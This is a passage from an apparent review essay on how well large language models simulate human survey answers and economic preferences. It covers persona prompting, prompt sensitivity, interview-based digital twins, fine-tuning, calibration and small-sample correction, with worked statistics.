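Language might affect patience through the way its grammar marks the future. In 2013 the economist Keith Chen reported that people save more if their language lets them use the present tense for the future, as German does. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models from before 2025. Both made more patient choices in languages of this kind, including German and Mandarin.

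In a related test in the virtual GPS, average patience across real countries has a correlation of −0.33 with a measure of how languages mark the future. GPT-4o mini produced a correlation of +0.23 when personas were prompted in local languages and −0.01 when all were prompted in English, which suggests that the prompt language caused the false pattern. It is unclear whether this agrees with Goli and Singh, because the virtual GPS may have labelled the measure the wrong way round. It calls the measure "weak future time reference", but under that label real speakers of languages like German would be *less* patient.

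A simulation that prompts each country's personas in that country's language can't separate the effect of nationality from the effect of language. Running the same personas in two languages would separate them.

### When one fact changes, others change with it

Changing the wording can also change what a model infers about details the prompt leaves out. A pricing experiment with real people randomly assigns prices to participants, so the groups are similar in other respects. With simulated customers, the model fills in the unstated details with whatever usually goes with the stated price, so the groups can differ in more than price.

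Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this with 40 supermarket products and the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. They set each product's price at eleven levels, from zero to twice the normal price, and prompted the model to fill in other facts. At higher prices, the model generated a higher price for a competing product, a longer shelf life and a higher price for the customer's last purchase, although the price an experimenter picks today can't affect what a real customer paid in the past.

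The simulated purchases were wrong too. Among 991 Americans who answered the same kind of question, demand fell as the price rose. Simulated demand first rose and then fell, even excluding the price of zero. Demographic traits in the prompt brought the curve closer to the human one but didn't correct it.

The problem can be written as a sum. Let *f*(*x*, *u*) be the simulated answer, where *x* is the fact that the researcher changes from 0 to 1 and *u* is everything the model infers. Then

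*f*(1, *u*₁) − *f*(0, *u*₀) = [*f*(1, *u*₀) − *f*(0, *u*₀)] + [*f*(1, *u*₁) − *f*(1, *u*₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of the fact alone, and the second is the effect of what the model inferred from it.

The same thing can happen with a persona's income. Suppose a researcher raises it from €2,000 to €6,000 a month and simulated patience rises by 0.40. If the model's answers reflect an assumption that the richer person is 1.5 points better at maths, and each point adds 0.20 to patience (a typical value in the virtual GPS), 0.30 of the increase comes from maths and 0.10 from income.

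Whether this is an error depends on the question. A researcher describing how rich and poor people differ needs the model to make such inferences accurately, because rich people tend to have more schooling. But a researcher estimating how a cash grant would change a poor family's patience needs only the first bracket, and the simulation would overstate the effect fourfold.

Gui and Toubia warn that the obvious remedy, stating maths, schooling and occupation in every prompt, gives these details too much weight. Shoppers don't always think about the price of a rival brand, and someone choosing between €100 now and €154 in a year doesn't first recall their school grades. Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model how the experiment is designed instead, and report that this improved the simulations in every model they tested.

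The patience questions in the Global Preference Survey (GPS) ask people to assume that there is no inflation, so that a larger sum next year doesn't suggest rising prices. A prompt about a cash grant could likewise state that only the person's income has changed. To check the model's answers, researchers would need to compare them with those of real people whose income changed by chance, such as lottery winners.

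### Order of options and other small changes

Changes to a prompt that carry no information about the person can still change a model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all of which now have successors. They asked each model 180 opinion questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 real countries. Two studies could therefore disagree about a culture only because they list the answer options in a different order.

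Khan and colleagues also tested whether a match on some values predicts a match on others. They had the five models answer a survey of cultural values as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their answers. Each model simulated a different set of 13 countries, so differences between models can't be separated from differences between countries. Groupings based on one or two of the six cultural dimensions were poor predictors of the grouping based on all six. The same was true of data from real countries, so the problem isn't specific to the models. For economic preferences, this means a good result for risk-taking is little evidence of a good result for trust.

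The third test was of whether a prompt can make a model answer as a typical person from a given country. With a simple instruction, the distance between simulated and real answers was 6.14 times the distance between real countries. With a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions, the distance was 1.94 times that between real countries. By this measure, answers from people in another country would be closer to the real answers than the model's were.

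The first figure is hard to believe. If countries have a standard deviation of 0.114, two of them typically differ by 0.114 × √2, or about 0.16, on a question. An error 6.14 times that size would be 0.99, almost the entire scale, so the models would have had to choose the opposite extreme nearly every time. Perhaps the real and simulated answers were on different scales. The second figure implies an error of about 0.31, roughly one step on a four-point scale, which is plausible. Part of that error is unavoidable, because a model has to choose a whole step while a country's average can lie between two.

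### Does a persona help at all?

A researcher can measure what the persona contributes by asking the same questions without one. Taday Morocho and colleagues did this with 31 questions from the World Values Survey and the records of 2,596 Americans. Their persona prompts gave up to eight traits, including sex, age, income and religion. The table shows how often the answers from two small models, Llama-2-13B from 2023 and Qwen3-4B from 2025, matched the real person's.

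| Model | Random guess | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 27.3% | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.3% | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Neither model changed significantly overall. The abstract's claim that personas in many cases significantly degrade performance is stronger than these results.

Some small groups did worse with personas. Qwen3-4B's accuracy for Buddhists fell from 40.9% to 38.3%, for example. But there were only 27 of them, with 31 answers each, so the standard error of either percentage is at least

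√(0.4 × 0.6 / 837) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

and the drop could easily be chance. Among larger groups, personas seem to have helped people whom the models otherwise predicted poorly. For the roughly 500 people with low incomes, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 36.6% with Llama and from 36.9% to 38.5% with Qwen. Llama's accuracy for people with medium incomes fell, which almost closed the gap between the two groups. The team's tests don't mark these changes as significant either, so they are only hints. Still, they count against the idea that personas generally harm disadvantaged groups.

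Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well personas reproduce differences between groups, which is their purpose. A model given no information about the respondent can produce a difference between women and men only by chance. Adding a persona makes it possible to reproduce the real gap, but even a perfect match would barely raise accuracy.

Newer models are also sensitive to framing. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, for 13 combinations of language and country. Depending on the version, the prompt gave no country, described the user as someone from the country, told the model to play someone from there, or asked about people there in the third person. Mentioning the country often changed the answers substantially, but did not always bring them closer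 to those of people in that country.

### Opposite conclusions

This freedom lets researchers reach almost any conclusion, even without meaning to. For example, earlier research had found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when they added "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time.

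One researcher could truthfully report a deep bias and another perfect impartiality, depending on whether the model was offered a neutral option or forced to choose. I would not treat either format as the correct one, because a neutral option can hide a slight leaning and a forced choice can make it look like a strong preference.

How accurate a simulation appears depends as much on the measure of accuracy as on the format. Gui and Toubia cite a 2024 analysis of 70 American experiments in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones but were systematically too large.

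Trying another prompt takes minutes, so it is more tempting than in research with people to keep trying until one gives the desired result. If the effect were equally likely to go in either direction with each prompt, independently of the others, someone who tried five prompts would get the desired direction at least once 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). There are few rules to prevent this. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) note that economic experiments on language models lack established guidelines, and propose seven practical tactics.

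One safeguard is to report the spread across models along with the average. In the eight versions of the virtual GPS, women's trust exceeds men's by 0.26 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between versions. The choice of version therefore matters far more than the luck of the draw, which is negligible with so many simulated respondents. If the eight versions were a random sample of models, the gap in a ninth would fall, with 95% confidence, within

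0.26 ± 2.36 × 0.12 × √(1 + 1/8)

or between about −0.04 and 0.56. The real gap of 0.07 lies inside this range, but so does no gap at all.

### Pre-registration and held-out data

Khan and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. For a simulation, the plan would have to specify the exact model version, the full prompt and its language, the temperature, how to handle unusable answers, and the measure of success. Anyone could then see whether the researchers had switched measures after seeing the results.

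However, pre-registration is easier to evade here than in research with people. A survey of 1,000 people leaves dated records such as invoices, while a researcher can run a simulation in private, keep the prompt that worked and register it the next day. Gui and Toubia registered their human survey in advance, which protects the benchmark but not the choice of prompt.

Held-out human data offer better protection. The researcher chooses the prompt using some of the real answers and tests it on the rest. What to hold out depends on the claim. For a claim about countries, a researcher could choose the prompt using 37 of the 74 countries and test it on the other 37. Holding out random individuals isn't enough, because the remaining Spaniards' answers give the Spanish average almost exactly. For a claim about new questions, the researcher must hold out questions. Because a model may have been trained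 on the published results of an old survey, the most convincing test uses answers that people gave after the model's training ended.

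## Do richer personas or further training help?

Richer personas improve predictions of opinions, but in the largest test so far they did not improve predictions of choices in economic games. Further training can restore some of the missing variety, and a small human sample can correct a wrong average. Most of these remedies need data from real people.

| Remedy | Human data it needs | Fault it mainly reduces | Effect on economic choices |
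|---|---|---|---|
| Long interview or questionnaire | Up to two hours with each person | Answers that are too alike | No improvement in five games |
| Measured traits, such as dislike of inequality | Test results for each person | Accepting nearly every offer | Clear improvement for responders in the ultimatum game |
| Personal values | Survey answers from the same country | Wrong country averages | Untested |
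| Several viewpoints per group | Population statistics only | Answers that are too alike | Untested |
| Training on a model's own risk labels | None | Choices that ignore the persona | Small shifts |
| Training on other people's answers | Many answers to the same questions | Wrong averages, too little variety | Smaller error, but almost no variety |
| Correction with a small sample | Real answers to the question itself | Wrong averages | Saves few participants |

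### A two-hour interview

For the 2026 revision of their paper, now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues described each of 1,052 Americans to Claude Opus 5.5 in five ways. The model received the person's demographic traits, a short self-description, their survey answers, an interview transcript, or the transcript and survey answers together. An AI voice interviewer had talked with each participant for about two hours in the summer of 2024 about their life story and views on society. The survey answers given to the model left out whatever it was about to predict.

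The table shows how often the model matched General Social Survey answers, how well it predicted five personality traits, and how far its choices in the games were from the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The games were the dictator game, both roles of the trust game, the public goods game, and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate.

| What the model knew | Survey answers matched | Correlation for personality | Error in the games |
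|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Always choosing the sample's most common answer would match 59.3% of the survey answers, so demographic traits alone add almost nothing. Interviews and survey answers each add about nine percentage points. In the games, the differences between the five descriptions aren't statistically significant. The correlation between a person's actual and simulated patterns of choices across the games was lower with the longer descriptions (0.45 to 0.50) than with demographic traits (0.56).

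Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The interviews may also contain too little relevant information. They included the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Someone who talks about her childhood, job and politics probably says much less about how she would divide money with a stranger.

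On the survey questions, the longer descriptions did restore some variety. When they included both interviews and survey answers, the standard deviation of the simulated answers rose from 70% to 87% of the participants' (a variance ratio of about 0.76 instead of 0.49). The older GPT-4o had shown little flattening on these questions even with demographic traits alone. The average correlation between simulated answers to two questions also fell from 0.36 to 0.21, compared with 0.12 among the participants.

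Survey answers also made accuracy more equal across political groups, while interviews alone had no clear effect. With demographic traits, the model was 7.9 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst. This gap shrank to 4.5 points with survey answers and 5.2 with both sources, but only to 6.9 with interviews alone. Participants' own consistency differed by 5.2 points between these groups, so the model may account for little of the remaining gap. With both sources, the gap between education groups also shrank, from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap by religious attendance grew. Interviews alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points. Accuracy for women and men was already nearly equal with demographic traits.

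(Three of the researchers are cofounders of Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and a fourth holds shares in it.)

### Five hundred earlier answers

A simulation of one particular person, built from extensive data about them, is often called a digital twin. Peng and colleagues created such twins by giving GPT-4.1 more than 500 of each person's earlier answers, including 34 on economic preferences. Yet in 19 new studies, the twins were barely more accurate than demographic personas.

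The model made little use of the extra detail. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed on average by 0.132 from the demographic persona's and by 0.252 from the real person's. The twins' answers also varied less than the real ones on 154 of 164 outcomes. They expressed more belief that people are fair and can be trusted than the real answers did, so even 500 answers did not remove a bias in trust, one of the six economic preferences.

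The choice of model explains little of this disappointing result. The team also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and the highest correlation with people's answers was 0.232. A more likely reason for the contrast with the interview study is that the twins' test questions were less similar to what the model had read. Park and colleagues tested survey simulations on other questions from the same survey, while Peng and colleagues tested their twins on new studies of topics such as hiring algorithms and online privacy.

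### Telling the model how a person behaves

If a life story contains too little information about economic choices, a researcher can give the model measurements of economic behaviour instead. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, created 1,000 agents from a survey of 1,000 Americans who made decisions for real money. Each prompt contained one person's scores on 21 traits, including altruism, trust, patience, risk aversion and willingness to punish, along with their age, sex, country and score on a reasoning test. The agents then divided 100 coins in the ultimatum game.

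Without personas, all three models accepted almost every offer above 20 coins. With personas, they rejected more low offers, and their acceptance rate rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people. The table shows how much the 21 traits reduced the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human decisions.

| Model | Responders | Proposers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 69% | 18% |
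| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 58% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | 24% | 23% |

Gemini did better with only six of the traits, which reduced the distance by 64% for responders and 33% for proposers.

Some of this success is just the return of information from the prompt. A person who scores high on punishing unfairness can be expected to reject unfair offers, and a simple formula could predict as much without a language model. Suppose a responder values an offer of *s* coins at

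*s* − *g*(100 − 2*s*)

where *g* is their dislike of ending up with less than the other player. They will then reject any offer below 100*g*/(1 + 2*g*), or 25 coins if *g* is 0.5. If this formula matched the human rejections as well as the agents did, the language model would have contributed nothing. Kitadai and colleagues ran no such baseline. They also had no version with only age and sex, so the traits' share of the improvement is unknown.

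Proposers are a harder test because their offers depend on what they think the other player will accept, and none of the 21 traits measures that belief. Gains were smaller for proposers in two of the three models, which is consistent with the suspicion that the agents mostly repeat what is in the prompt.

The human game decisions came from a different group of people than the traits did, so the study can show that the simulated decisions became more human overall, but not that each agent rejected the offers that the person with its traits would reject. A stricter design would use the same people for both and withhold from the model every measure of the preference being predicted. Park and colleagues did this for personality, removing all answers about a trait before the model predicted it.

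### Values instead of labels

Personas built from demographic traits do worst on differences between countries. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, describe people by their values instead. To simulate Moldovans, they drew real Moldovan respondents from the World Values Survey and turned each one's answers on subjects such as religion, authority and family into short descriptions. The model then answered other survey questions as each of these people, and the team averaged the answers.

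The tests covered ten countries, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Iceland, and recent models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. For most model-country pairs, value personas predicted the average answers better than a country name or demographic traits. The improvement was largest in countries where the other methods did badly, such as Ghana. Adding a person's nationality to their values made only a modest difference.

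This suggests that models can predict how a person with given values would answer, but estimate poorly how common those values are in Ghana. If so, the method might also help with economic preferences. A researcher could sample respondents from the World Values Survey, prompt a model with personas based on their values, ask it the GPS questions, and check whether the ranking of countries improves. Abels and colleagues tested the method only on survey questions, not on behavioural tasks.

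The simulated answers still varied too little, so the team added a calibration. Raising the temperature spreads the answers out, but it also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. To prevent this, the calibration gives option *k*, with original probability *p*ₖ and scale value *r*ₖ, a new probability proportional to

*p*ₖ^(1/*T*) × e^(β*r*ₖ)

The temperature *T* controls the spread, and β tilts the probabilities towards one end of the scale to restore the original average. The team chose *T* for each question using human answers to the other questions. The calibrated answers varied about as much as the human ones.

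The calibration only works with three or more options. With two, the average determines both probabilities, so the calibration would have no effect on the GPS choice between €160 for sure and a 50% chance of €300. It also can't correct a wrong average, because it is designed to leave the average unchanged.

### Several viewpoints in each group

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to restore variety without using survey answers. For each question, a language model adds relevant traits, such as religion or education, to age and sex. The program combines these traits into groups using public population statistics, and the model writes several viewpoints for each group. A model then estimates the probability of each answer from each viewpoint, and the program averages these estimates, first within groups and then across them.

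To test the groups separately, the team reconstructed each group's real answers from two international surveys. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using several viewpoints instead of one reduced the distance between simulated and real answers, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, by 29.9%, from 0.381 to 0.267.

Averaging over several viewpoints can spread the answers out even if none of the viewpoints is accurate, and that alone may help an overconfident model. There is some evidence that the demographic traits also help, because leaving them out while keeping several viewpoints made the results worse in most tests. But weighting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by size. If the groups' answers were right, weighting by size should work better. Wu and colleagues found that errors tended to be larger for larger groups, which may explain the result but is itself worrying.

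The questions covered politics, values and health, and the study did not test whether differences between groups were the right size. More variety within groups would help with economic preferences only if it left the differences between groups intact.

### Training a model to follow a persona

Further training changes the model itself, whereas a persona changes only its prompt. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B made the same choices between gambles and sure sums when simulating women as when simulating men. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* describes a three-step training process meant to correct this.

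1. A language model labels each of the 400 invented personas as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse.
2. A program gives each persona two ready-made statements, one that fits its label and one that doesn't. A risk-loving persona might get one statement about the thrill of risky bets and another about preferring safer options.
3. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, makes the model more likely to produce the fitting statement and less likely to produce the other.

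For each persona, the third step reduces the loss

−ln σ(β × [ln(*p*₊/*q*₊) − ln(*p*₋/*q*₋)])

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the model's current probabilities for the fitting and the unfitting statement, *q*₊ and *q*₋ are the probabilities before training, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). At the start the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the first probability and halves the second, the bracket becomes ln 4. With β = 1, the loss then falls to −ln 0.8, or 0.22.

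The researchers tested the trained models on new invented personas, and the estimated risk parameters moved in the intended direction. For personas who avoid risk with both gains and losses, Llama's weight on losses rose from 0.32 to 0.55, but losses still counted for less than gains because the weight was below 1. The parameter for gains barely changed, from 1.220 to 1.212, and still indicated risk-loving preferences. OLMo's parameters changed even less.

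The training uses no human choices. Its labels come from the same kind of classification in which Llama had greatly exaggerated the gap between women and men. Training on such labels may teach a model to act on exaggerated differences that it had previously only stated. The researchers report results for four types of risk attitude, but not for women and men.

### Training on real answers

Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' answers and tested it on the others. When the prompt included interviews and survey answers, this training raised the share of survey answers the model matched from 69.0% to 75.2%, more than Claude Opus 5.5 matched without such training. A version trained and tested with only demographic traits reached 62.2%, so the training worked well only when the model had detailed information about the person.

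In the games, the trained models had the lowest errors of any simulation, 0.24 with detailed information and 0.25 with demographic traits. They achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer, which flattens the differences that a study of demographic groups is meant to measure. In a hypothetical dictator game, six players in ten give half and four give nothing, so the average gift is 30%. Predicting 30% for everyone produces an average error of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting 50% produces an error of 0.20. A model can therefore reduce its error by finding a better single answer, without learning who is generous.

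The people in this test came from the same sample as those in the training data, so the result isn't evidence about groups missing from that data. To support a claim about a new country, researchers would have to leave whole countries out of the training and test the model on them.

Training can also make a simulation worse. Wu and colleagues compared their method with one by Cao and co-authors, who train models on real survey results, and tested both on questions left out of the training. With Mistral-7B, the trained model was clearly better, at a distance of 0.217 from the real answers compared with 0.292. With Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model's distance was 0.539, worse than the 0.394 from naming the country in the prompt. Peng and colleagues also tried basing their digital twins on Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on data from many psychological experiments, but it did worse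 than GPT-4.1.

### Correcting an average with a small sample

A researcher can also leave the model alone and correct its results afterwards. The method, called prediction-powered inference, needs real answers from a small sample, simulated answers from the same people, and simulated answers from many others in the same population:

estimate = real average + λ × (simulated average of the others − simulated average of the sample)

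Suppose 100 real women play the dictator game with 100 tokens and give 29 on average. Personas based on these women give 38, and personas based on 10,000 other women give 40. The model greatly overstates giving, but this error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference of two tokens suggests that these 100 women may be a little less generous than women in general.

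The best λ depends on how well the simulation tells people apart. With so many additional personas, it is close to

λ = *r* × (real standard deviation / simulated standard deviation)

where *r* is the correlation between real and simulated gifts. If *r* is 0.26 and the standard deviations are 22 and 11, λ is 0.52, and the estimate is 29 + 0.52 × 2, or about 30 tokens.

The correction removes the bias, but it adds little precision. It can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most *r*², here about 7%, so adding 10,000 simulated women to a sample of 100 real women improves precision about as much as asking seven more real women. *r* would have to be about 0.71 to halve the number of participants needed for the same precision.

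In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested digital twins on 12 behavioural experiments. The twins were based on the same 500 answers as those of Peng and colleagues and ran on GPT-4.1 mini. The highest correlation was 0.26, and the median was 0.028. In one experiment the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 among people, but the correlation was 0.003, so using them could not have reduced the number of participants needed by even one. Newer models didn't change the results much. In a study of how American Democrats and Republicans see each other, GPT-5.4 reached an average correlation of 0.22, and none of the six models reduced the variance by more than 6.9%. When the researchers estimated λ from a small sample, as they would have to in practice, the correction often made the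 estimate less precise.

Demographic personas help even less. In the earlier dictator game example, predictions based on sex can reach an *r*² of at most 0.8%. A researcher can usually get the same benefit without a language model by adjusting the human sample for sex.

### If you need the people anyway

The remedies that work best require the data that simulation was supposed to replace. The GPS questions take about a sixteenth as long as a two-hour interview, so anyone who wants to know the economic preferences of 1,052 people would do better to ask them those questions directly. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, or about $63,000 in total.

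Defenders of the approach can reply that researchers need to collect such data only once and can reuse the same interviews for many later questions, including ones nobody had thought of at the time. Value personas can draw on existing surveys. Shorter interviews might also be enough. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the model still matched 67.1% of the survey answers, which preserves about three-quarters of the gain over demographic traits.

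This reply is convincing for opinions but much weaker for economic preferences, because the same interviews did not improve predictions in the games. Park and colleagues themselves say the interviews are worth the expense only if later questions are about subjects the interviews covered.

A small human sample is still a useful check. A hundred real answers measure an average to within about 0.2 standard deviations, which is enough to detect an error of 0.35, the average error Peng and colleagues found. But for that question, the real answers are already a better estimate than the simulation. The simulation is useful only for questions the researcher did not ask real people, and the researcher has to assume it performs about as well on those as on the questions checked. In the 12 experiments with digital twins, the correlation with real people ranged from about zero to 0.26, so a good result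 on one question is weak evidence that the simulation will do well on another.

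## What do models know about how preferences differ?

Recent models describe the distribution of people's choices in economic games much more accurately than they reproduce it by playing. It is less clear how much they know about differences between groups. The evidence is fairly good for sex and age and poor for countries. ("Know" means here only that some way of asking gets an accurate answer out of the model.)

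### Knowledge, imitation and default behaviour

A model's knowledge of how preferences are distributed can differ from its imitation of a person and from its default behaviour. It may correctly report that about a third of people give nothing in the dictator game, yet give half when it plays a 40-year-old Spaniard, and also give half when a user asks it to divide some money without mentioning a persona. Llama 3 8B, for example, labelled almost all women as risk-averse, yet its choices between gambles and sure sums hardly differed between women and men.

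A model can fail to simulate a distribution accurately even when it has the information it needs. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability the model gave to the answer "heads" was often far from the stated one. The model came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the probability directly.

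A survey simulation resembles the single flip, because each persona answers a question once in a fresh request. If simulated Kenyans all make the same choice, the model may still have accurate information about how real Kenyans differ. A successful imitation is better evidence of what the model knows than a failed one, because a model is unlikely to match many groups repeatedly without some information about them.

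### Asking for shares instead of answers

The obvious test is to ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option. A researcher can then compare this stated distribution with the answers the model gives when playing members of that group.

Meister and colleagues did this with five models that newer ones have since overtaken. The models predicted how groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country had answered 200 survey questions, and how Americans of different groups had rated 235 books. The error is half the sum of the differences between the real shares *y* and the predicted shares *ŷ*:

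error = ½ × Σ |*y*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ|

The table gives the average error for three ways of getting a distribution from the model. If 70% of a group choose the first of two options and the model's distribution gives that option 50%, the error is 0.2. The last column uses the probabilities the model assigns to each option. These match the shares of answers a researcher would get by running the same persona very many times at a temperature of 1.

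| Model | Stated distribution | 30 answers in a row | Answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | n/a |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | n/a |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same share produces an error of 0.363. All five stated distributions have a lower error than that, and all three sets of answer probabilities have a higher one.

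The middle column is harder to interpret because it includes sampling error. Even thirty random draws from the *true* distribution would have an error of 0.115. If this error combines with the model's own as independent errors do, GPT-3.5 Turbo's error would be √(0.291² + 0.115²) ≈ 0.313, close to the 0.318 in the table. Sampling error therefore explains most of its loss of accuracy. For Claude Opus the same calculation gives 0.254, well below the 0.325 in the table, so that model did lose accuracy when it wrote out answers.

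The answer probabilities contain some of the missing information, but they are overconfident. Softening GPT-4's probabilities with a temperature setting reduced its error from 0.550 to 0.273. The same correction reduced Llama 3 70B's error only from 0.495 to 0.469, so overconfidence can't be that model's only problem. A model's stated distribution and its answer probabilities can even disagree about which answer is most common in a group. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) aims to measure this conflict.

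Stated distributions are more accurate than answer probabilities in other models too. *SimBench* (2025) found this for every chat-tuned model it tested, and used answer probabilities only for base models. This suggests that chat-tuning leaves much of the information in place but distorts the probabilities of single answers. To check, researchers could compare a base model's answer probabilities with the stated distributions of its chat-tuned version, group by group. They could also look for information about groups in a model's internal activity, where Cook and colleagues found a pattern that shifts offers between selfish and fair. Nobody seems to have done either for economic preferences.

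Stated distributions are more accurate than answer probabilities, but they aren't necessarily good. On the American survey questions and the books, GPT-4's stated distributions had an average error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed other people's answers. Meister and colleagues find this lead unimpressive, because nobody would base a social science survey on participants' guesses about other people.

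### Stated distributions in economic games

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) made the same comparison for nine decisions in seven economic games, including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. The human decisions come from MobLab, a platform with players from more than 50 countries. The simulated distribution comes from prompting each model many times for one player's decision, and the stated distribution comes from asking the model once about all players. The table gives each distribution's average Wasserstein distance from the human decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

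| Model | Simulated | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.9 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 9.4 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

Of the 17 models tested both ways, 16 came closer to the real players when they stated the distribution than when they simulated players. Even the best stated distribution could be improved, since random resampling of the real players gives a distance of about 2. In the dictator game, the simulated players of all nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were exactly 25.8 points from the real ones, most likely because every simulated player made the same choice, presumably an equal split.

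Some of the improvement requires no knowledge of people, because any spread-out distribution tends to be closer to the data than a single answer. Against Engel's dictator game data, a simulation in which everyone gives half would be at least 27 points off. A simulation with gifts spread evenly from 0 to 100 would be about 22 points off, even though it uses no information about people. Distances of 5 to 10 points are much smaller, so the models probably contain information about how people play.

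The gap narrows when the prompt contains a real player's earlier moves. In repeated games, GPT-4.1 was closer when it predicted each player's next move (6.9) than when it stated the overall distribution (9.6). The histories presumably bring some of the variety among real players into the simulation.

The psychology model Centaur, by contrast, was among the best at producing human-like decisions and the worst at describing them. So an inaccurate description of a distribution doesn't prove that a model lacks the information either.

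These results are seriously limited for group research because the models described all MobLab players together, not subgroups such as women or Germans. A model could describe the whole population perfectly and still be unable to predict how its groups differ. The missing test is to ask a model what share of 30-year-old Kenyan women would take €160 rather than the draw, repeat the question for other groups and countries, and compare the replies with the real GPS answers.

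If the stated distributions were accurate, a researcher could draw simulated answers from them with a random number generator, as Meister and colleagues suggest. This would restore the variety within a group but not the links between answers, because separate distributions for patience and trust don't show whether patient people are also trusting. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) uses a compromise, in which the model gives probabilities for each persona and the program averages them. If every persona has a 60% chance of choosing one option and a 40% chance of choosing another, the average keeps the 40%, which would be lost if the model gave only the most likely answer for each persona.

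### What the virtual GPS adds about groups

The virtual GPS has only answers in role, collected between August 2024 and October 2025. But its results suggest which group differences the eight model versions have information about. The team estimated

real score = *a* + *b* × simulated score + controls

and compared *b* with different traits held constant.

| Preference | No controls | Country held constant | Sex, age and maths held constant |
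|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 0.213 | 0.208 | 0.028 |
| Patience | 0.071 | 0.091 | −0.021 |
| Negative reciprocity | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.013 |
| Positive reciprocity | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| Altruism | 0.075 | 0.082 | 0.034 |
| Trust | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| Average | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.020 |

As the last row shows, the models' success comes from information about sex, age and maths rather than countries. The last column controls for these three characteristics, and what remains depends mainly on where the models place countries and regions. It is close to zero, and for patience it is negative, so among people with the same three characteristics, those who seem more patient in the simulation are slightly less patient in reality.

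*b* can be small either because a model misses real differences in preferences or because it exaggerates them. Each extra point in maths raises real willingness to take risks by about 0.05 and simulated willingness by about 0.20. If nothing else varied, *b* would be 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 even if the model ranked everyone correctly. The actual *b* for risk-taking is 0.21, so the models seem to get the pattern right here but exaggerate its size.

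Differences between countries are the harder case. The models may lack the information, or they may have it but fail to use it when answering as a persona. One clue is that the models' results agree less on gaps between cultures. Across pairs of model versions, the rank correlation averages only 0.300 for these gaps, compared with 0.815 for gaps by sex, age and ability.

High agreement does not show that the models are right. One can think of each simulated gap as the sum of the truth, an error that all models share and an error of the model's own. The correlation between two models is then

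(variance of truth + variance of shared error) / total variance

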